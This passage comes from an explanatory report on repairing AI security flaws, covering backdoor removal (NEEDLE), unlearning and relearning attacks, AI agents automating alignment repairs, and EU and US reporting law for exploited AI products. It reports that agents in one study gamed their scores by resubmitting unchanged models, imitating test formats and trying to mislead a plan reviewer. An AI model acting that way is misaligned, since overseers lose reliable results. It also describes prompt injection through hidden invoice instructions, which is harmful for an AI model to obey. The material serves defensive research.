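| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave very uneven results, so removing one backdoor didn't mean it would remove another. CROW, which adds a penalty during fine-tuning to keep the model's successive layers consistent, worked well on Gemma, but the model lost 14.8% of its performance on tests of ability and its rate of harmful responses rose by almost 20 percentage points.

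NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, edits the weights directly. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers average these for answers with and without the trigger. The difference between the averages, after some adjustment, gives a direction b that represents the backdoor. The simplest edit changes a layer's output weights W so that they can no longer contribute anything in that direction:

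W′ = W − b(bᵀW), where b has length 1

Multiplying both sides by bᵀ gives bᵀW′ = 0, so the contribution is gone. But the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, this simple edit raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore changes the weights only along the part of b that doesn't overlap with four refusal directions, and then corrects for small changes that build up from layer to layer. This reduced the increase to about 6 points.

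Across all six backdoors, NEEDLE lowered each model's performance on the ability tests by less than 1%. It also changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts much less than the fine-tuning methods did. It was least successful against backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, because those refusals closely resemble the ones NEEDLE is meant to preserve. On Qwen, up to 15.5% of those attacks still worked.

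NEEDLE's main limit is that the engineer has to know the trigger, so a scanner or an investigator must find it first. This knowledge also gives NEEDLE an advantage in the comparison with methods that work without it. Most of the evidence comes from models with about four billion weights, and the paper is still under peer review.

Other researchers are trying to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes planting a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then removing it. Because backdoors seem to share internal mechanisms, removing it also substantially weakened three unknown ones at once. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that adversarial training that alters the model's internal activity instead of its input also improved removal without the trigger.

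These results make removal look more promising than it did in 2024. But an engineer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that a repair worked, because a model that still had the backdoor would also pass ordinary tests. A company that suspects a backdoor in a downloaded model should usually replace the model with one from a trusted publisher. Repair makes more sense when the company has put a lot of work into the model and knows the trigger.

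### Whether unlearning lasts

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists several uses, including removing copyrighted text and sensitive or harmful knowledge. Most methods fine-tune the model on the data it should forget. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step so the model becomes worse at predicting that data.

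Suppose a company has trained a model on personnel records and wants to remove that information from it. After unlearning, the model may no longer answer questions about an employee's salary. To check whether the knowledge is gone, researchers run a relearning test, in which they briefly train the model on some of the forgotten data and measure how quickly its old answers return.

Many methods do badly on this test. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent and two other common methods quickly recovered what they had lost. The paper's own method resisted this recovery better, but not as well as retraining without the data. The method introduced in *BLADE* (2026) had the best combined score of eight in one comparison, but its performance also declined when researchers trained the model on the forgotten data again.

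*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearned knowledge returns because existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. The paper's method targets minor components instead, and it significantly reduced the recovery of knowledge about cyberattacks and biology. This is encouraging, but each new method needs independent testing.

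A relearning test can be harsher than a real attack. Someone who already has the salary records gains little by teaching them to the model again. The test results matter more if an attacker can use part of the data to recover the rest, or if later fine-tuning for another purpose happens to restore the data. For personnel records, a company that can afford it should retrain the model without them. Unlearning is more useful as a temporary measure while the company prepares the new model, especially if outsiders can't fine-tune the old one.

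### Using AI to speed up repairs

Researchers normally need many slow experiments to find a training method that improves a model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave this work to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures, including prompt injection, deception and making up facts, and selected small models that showed each one. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours.

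Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions. They also weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. For each safety test, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

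(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore get 0.5. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents never saw. For prompt injection, this test involved an agent using tools, unlike the tests used to develop the repair. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

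The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each person received $150 an hour. The comparison is uneven because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

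In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repair used only about 2,400 examples. The repaired model scored 65% for good behaviour in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full safety training. Both scores cover only the ten failures in the study.

A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor could have missed subtler cases.

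*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The risk is greatest where success is hard to measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests and acknowledge that their results may not extend to harder cases.

The study is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for a repair once a reliable test exists. A supplier could use such agents to try hundreds of repairs for the invoice attack in two days, but it would first have to build several different tests of that behaviour. Its own staff would also need to check the chosen repair for lost abilities, since the study's automatic check allowed fairly large drops in ability.

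### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The supplier of a hosted model can deploy a repaired version to every customer at once. It can also add a filter, restore an earlier version or shut down the model without asking customers to install anything. This is a major advantage when an attack is spreading.

A repair to the model can also change a customer's application overnight. If the repaired model treats more invoices as suspicious, the customer's assistant might stop processing genuine ones. Some customers may prefer to stay on the old version until they have tested the new one, but they then keep the flaw as well. A sensible contract would require the supplier to give notice of ordinary updates but allow it to make urgent security changes immediately.

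A supplier that has published its model's weights can remove the file from a repository and release a repaired version, but it can't recall existing copies, and attackers can keep using them. Other developers may have fine-tuned the old model and published the results under new names, and each of those models may need its own repair. Anyone who has the repaired model's weights can also fine-tune it, which may restore knowledge that the supplier tried to remove.

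Customers with their own copy of a model can scan its weights and apply a method such as NEEDLE, which customers using a hosted model cannot do. They can also keep the old version for comparison as long as they need it, and nobody can change their model without their knowledge.

The company's prompt-injection filter is a model of this kind. If its publisher announced that it contained a backdoor, the company would have to find every copy, take it out of service and install a replacement itself. Cryptographic hashes would identify exact copies but not fine-tuned versions, because their weights differ. The company's AI bill of materials should therefore record which original model each of its models came from, so that after a warning about an original, the company can also find the versions built on it.

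## What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to AI products as well as ordinary software. When attackers exploit a flaw in an AI product, its supplier may have to tell the authorities within a day, often before a fix exists. The EU's AI Act adds security requirements specific to AI, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The United States relies more on state laws and voluntary guidance.

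### What manufacturers must report

The CRA took effect in December 2024, and most of its requirements will apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers products that were already on the market. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' guide *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), two kinds of event trigger the duty.

The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident, which harms or could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could let malicious code run. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who takes over the channel a manufacturer uses to send security updates.

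A newly discovered vulnerability isn't reportable on its own without evidence that someone has maliciously exploited it. The legal deadlines therefore don't normally start when a researcher privately reports a malicious invoice to a supplier.

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility, or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This seems broad enough to include prompt injection, at least when a stranger's email can make a product take a harmful action. A CVE identifier is optional on the reporting form, so a supplier can't avoid the duty to report a flaw just because it has no CVE record.

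The manufacturer then has to send three reports:

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware; lists the EU countries where the product is known to be available | Within 24 hours; also states whether the cause may be malicious |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware; describes the flaw, the attack and any protective measures | Within 72 hours; gives an initial assessment and any protective measures |
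| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

Companies should check these deadlines against an official source. *Get Ready*, a guide by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, gives the right final deadline for vulnerabilities in the main text but swaps the two periods in a table heading.

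The 14-day deadline suits ordinary software, where a patch usually completes the work. For a flaw in a model, the first mitigation may be to withdraw a permission, which takes minutes, so the final report could be due long before the supplier finishes retraining the model. If nobody finds a mitigation, the 14-day period does not start.

### When the deadlines start

Under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer counts as aware that someone is exploiting its product once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The manufacturer doesn't need to know the cause, the attacker's identity or the full extent of the damage.

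Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* describes a customer who reports at 4.30 p.m. on a Friday, during business hours, that data is leaving several devices. The manufacturer has to assess the report immediately, because if it waits until Monday, its early warning may be late. But the law doesn't require weekend staff, and if a message arrives outside business hours, the deadline doesn't start before someone notices it.

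This is a reasonable concession to small firms, though it gives a manufacturer that monitors its products all weekend an earlier deadline than one that doesn't. Manufacturers should record when each warning arrived and what they knew at each stage, because a regulator may question when they became aware.

### Who receives the reports

The manufacturer files each report once, through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. The CSIRT passes the information to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and to the authorities that enforce the CRA. It can delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances, for example if wider circulation would create a security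 risk.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The law sets no fixed deadline for this, but the CSIRT can inform users itself if the manufacturer takes too long. The Commission's guidance doesn't require manufacturers to publish details that would help other attackers. A supplier could therefore tell customers to turn off outgoing email without showing them the text of the malicious invoice.

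According to Werry and colleagues, the CRA's reporting duty doesn't require manufacturers to fix what they report. From December 2027, the CRA will require them to address security risks through updates during a product's support period. CISA's BOD 26-04 already sets repair deadlines, but only for US federal agencies.

A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Hogan Lovells writes that fines may follow "once the CRA penalty framework applies", which probably means December 2027, since only certain parts of the CRA started early. Mondaq's guide to the deadlines is less careful and presents the fines as already available. Small firms won't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

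### Which AI products are covered

The CRA covers "products with digital elements", which include software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Whether it covers AI software depends largely on where the software runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) dates the Commission's final guidance to 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, software is a product under that guidance if users obtain it and run it on their own systems, but not if it runs remotely and users only access it.

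| AI product | Does the CRA's reporting duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Email assistant that customers install | Yes |
| Browser extension or phone app with an AI function | Yes |
| Chatbot available only through a website | Generally no |
| Assistant that a company builds only for its own staff | No, because the company doesn't supply it to the market |
| Free open-source library that its developer doesn't monetise | Not as a manufacturer's product; some supporting organisations have duties from December 2027 |
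| AI in a medical device | Generally no, because separate EU rules apply |

Remote software can count as part of an installed product if the manufacturer developed it, or had it developed on its behalf, and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the official text of the CRA, calls this "remote data processing". For example, if an installed assistant can't search documents without its manufacturer's own server, that server falls within the CRA.

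A model rented from another company probably doesn't meet this test, because the official text excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. But the installed assistant is still a product, so if it follows the rented model's output and sends a confidential file to a stranger, its manufacturer can't easily argue that the flaw is entirely someone else's.

Manufacturers must report flaws in third-party components they integrate. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says this duty begins once they confirm that their own product is affected. A company whose product includes a vulnerable copy of PyTorch would therefore have to report an attack that exploits the vulnerability, even though another organisation maintains PyTorch.

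The program that loads a model's weights clearly counts as software, but it is debatable whether a file of weights sold on its own does, since the weights are learned numbers.

The exclusion of most standalone online services leaves a large gap for AI, because many people use models only through a website. NIS2, an EU directive on network security, partly fills this gap by covering medium-sized and large cloud providers, but it requires them to report significant incidents, not every actively exploited vulnerability. A supplier's duty to report the same attack could therefore depend on whether its customer used a desktop program or a browser, which seems odd.

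Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that manufacturers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it if they put a product on the EU market.

### Whether the reporting platform works

ENISA opened the platform on 11 September, the day the duty began, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA published the web address only the day before, which left manufacturers little time to prepare. The platform was only in English and had no automated connection, so manufacturers had to enter each notification by hand.

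The platform's countdown could also show the wrong deadline. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, explains that the counter showed the second report as due 48 hours after the first. A manufacturer that sent its early warning after two hours would therefore see a deadline of 50 hours, although the law allows 72. ENISA planned to correct this. It upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November, but didn't say in its announcement on *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* whether the upgrade fixed the counter.

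Neither page gives the number of reports received. ENISA has to publish its first trend report within 24 months of the start date, so official figures might not appear until September 2028. Even then, it may be hard to tell how many reports involve AI, because none of the form fields that Werry and colleagues list records whether a product uses AI. The platform also doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, which could reveal flaws before attackers use them.

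### The AI Act's security requirements

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems include many that affect people's access to work, education or essential services, such as most models that screen job applicants. An assistant that summarises emails normally wouldn't be high-risk.

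The article specifically covers five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these kinds of attacks. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a CV could fall under either adversarial examples or model flaws.

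The law addresses machine learning more directly than most older security rules do, but it sets no maximum attack success rate and no repair deadline. Because it uses the phrases "appropriate" and "where appropriate", the provider decides how much protection the CV model needs, and a regulator decides later whether it was enough.

A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. Some legal summaries still give the original date of August 2026 for the listed uses, so a company relying on one might think it is already breaking the law.

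The postponement doesn't apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Act puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the provider must:

1. Evaluate the model, including with documented adversarial tests.
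2. Assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since August 2025. The fourth includes protecting model weights from theft, but "adequate" protection could mean stopping an ordinary criminal or stopping a hostile state. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 asks providers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. This makes the duty easier to assess, though providers still have considerable freedom in choosing those attackers.

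### How a standard can prove compliance

EU laws often set a broad goal and leave the technical details to a harmonised standard. For the AI Act, the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write one. If it accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers for its system (the "presumption of conformity").

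Suppose a standard described how to test a CV model against poisoned data. The provider could use its test records to show compliance with that part of Article 15. An authority could still challenge this evidence, for instance by showing that the provider hadn't followed the standard. The presumption of conformity also wouldn't cover an attack that the standard left out. A provider may choose another method, but must then show itself that the method meets the law.

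The planned AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, so it can't create a presumption of conformity yet. ETSI's EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 are published standards on AI security, but that alone doesn't create the presumption either. Delays in the standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and the new dates will help providers only if the standards are ready well in advance.

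Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that is also a product under the CRA counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if three conditions hold. The product must meet the CRA's own security requirements, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities as the CRA requires, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

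This avoids some duplicate paperwork, but to satisfy the third condition, a manufacturer has to address attacks on the model as well as secure the login page and the server. This route doesn't cover the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. A recruitment tool available only as a website would probably fall outside the CRA, so its provider couldn't use this route.

The CRA also relies on harmonised standards. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reported in October 2026 that the standards certain manufacturers need to assess their own products were not yet available. Ordinary products don't need an outside assessment, but some "important" ones do if no suitable standard exists.

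### An exploited flaw, hour by hour

Suppose the company in the example sells its email assistant as a program that other businesses install. It makes its security decisions in Ireland and sells to customers in several EU countries. On Monday at 9 a.m., a customer reports that the assistant has sent a confidential contract to a stranger.

The company checks its logs and finds hidden instructions in an invoice. By 3 p.m., it is reasonably certain that an attacker has exploited its product, so the CRA deadlines start then:

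| Time | Hours since awareness | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | −6 | The company receives the report and must assess it immediately |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | 0 | The company becomes aware; it must also inform affected users in good time |
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | 24 | The early warning is due |
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | 48 | The company releases an update that blocks messages to unknown addresses |
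| Thursday, 3 p.m. | 72 | The fuller notification is due |
| Wednesday, two weeks after the update | 384 | The final report is due |

The law requires the first two reports "without undue delay", so the company shouldn't wait until the deadlines to send them. If it gives customers a useful workaround on Monday evening, the 14-day period for the final report could start then, which would make that report due earlier.

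The customer may have a separate duty if the contract contains personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it must generally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the customer learned on Monday at 9 a.m. that personal data had leaked, its deadline would be Thursday at 9 a.m., six hours before the company's. A report through ENISA's platform doesn't satisfy this duty.

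The AI Act probably adds no requirements for the company, because an ordinary email assistant isn't a high-risk system. The supplier of the underlying model may have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the theft of one contract would rarely qualify, because the Act limits the term to events such as deaths, major disruption to critical infrastructure and serious damage to property.

### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

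The United States has no federal equivalent of the CRA's general reporting duty. NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, and state laws on advanced AI mostly apply to the largest developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the developers it covers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California has had a similar law since January 2026, with a normal reporting deadline of 15 days. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which could show whether a developer follows its own plan.

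These laws focus on catastrophic harm. A malicious invoice that exposed one company's contract would probably not trigger a report in New York or California, but the CRA could require one from even a small software firm. The state laws can apply to a developer's models whether customers install them or use them online, so they don't have the CRA's gap for hosted services.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that falsely told customers it had completed an audit might still face a deception claim under consumer law.

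### How voluntary guidance acquires legal force

Guidance can become binding when a customer writes it into a contract. The US Department of Defense does this with NIST SP 800-171, a set of controls for protecting sensitive government information. In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had failed to meet cybersecurity terms in its contracts. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its use of the NIST controls, but a consultant later scored it at −142. The case didn't concern AI, but a government contract could make NIST's AI overlays binding in the same way once they exist.

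Legislators can also reward companies for following guidance. Texas's AI law offers a defence to certain companies that discover their own violations and substantially follow NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar one. Ohio offers a defence against some data-breach claims to companies whose security programmes reasonably conform to recognised frameworks, including the CIS Controls. Neither law requires companies to adopt the guidance, but those that do have a good reason to keep evidence of it.

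In a negligence claim, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and published guidance can help show what was reasonable. California's attorney general wrote in a 2016 report that failing to implement all applicable CIS Controls "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". This was an official's view, not a court ruling. There seems to be no reported decision that treats the SANS guidelines for AI as the legal standard of care.

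Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), coal barges sank in a storm while under tow. A US appeals court held the tugboats' owner liable because the tugs had no working radios, even though most of the industry didn't provide them. A court could similarly find that an AI supplier should have blocked an easy, well-known attack that most of its competitors ignored.

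A contract that only requires a supplier to "follow the SANS guidelines" would be hard to enforce, because the guidelines set no deadlines and leave many choices open. The company selling the email assistant would do better to require its model supplier to report any known exploitation within a few hours. The company could then investigate its own product promptly and have the information it needs for its 24-hour warning.
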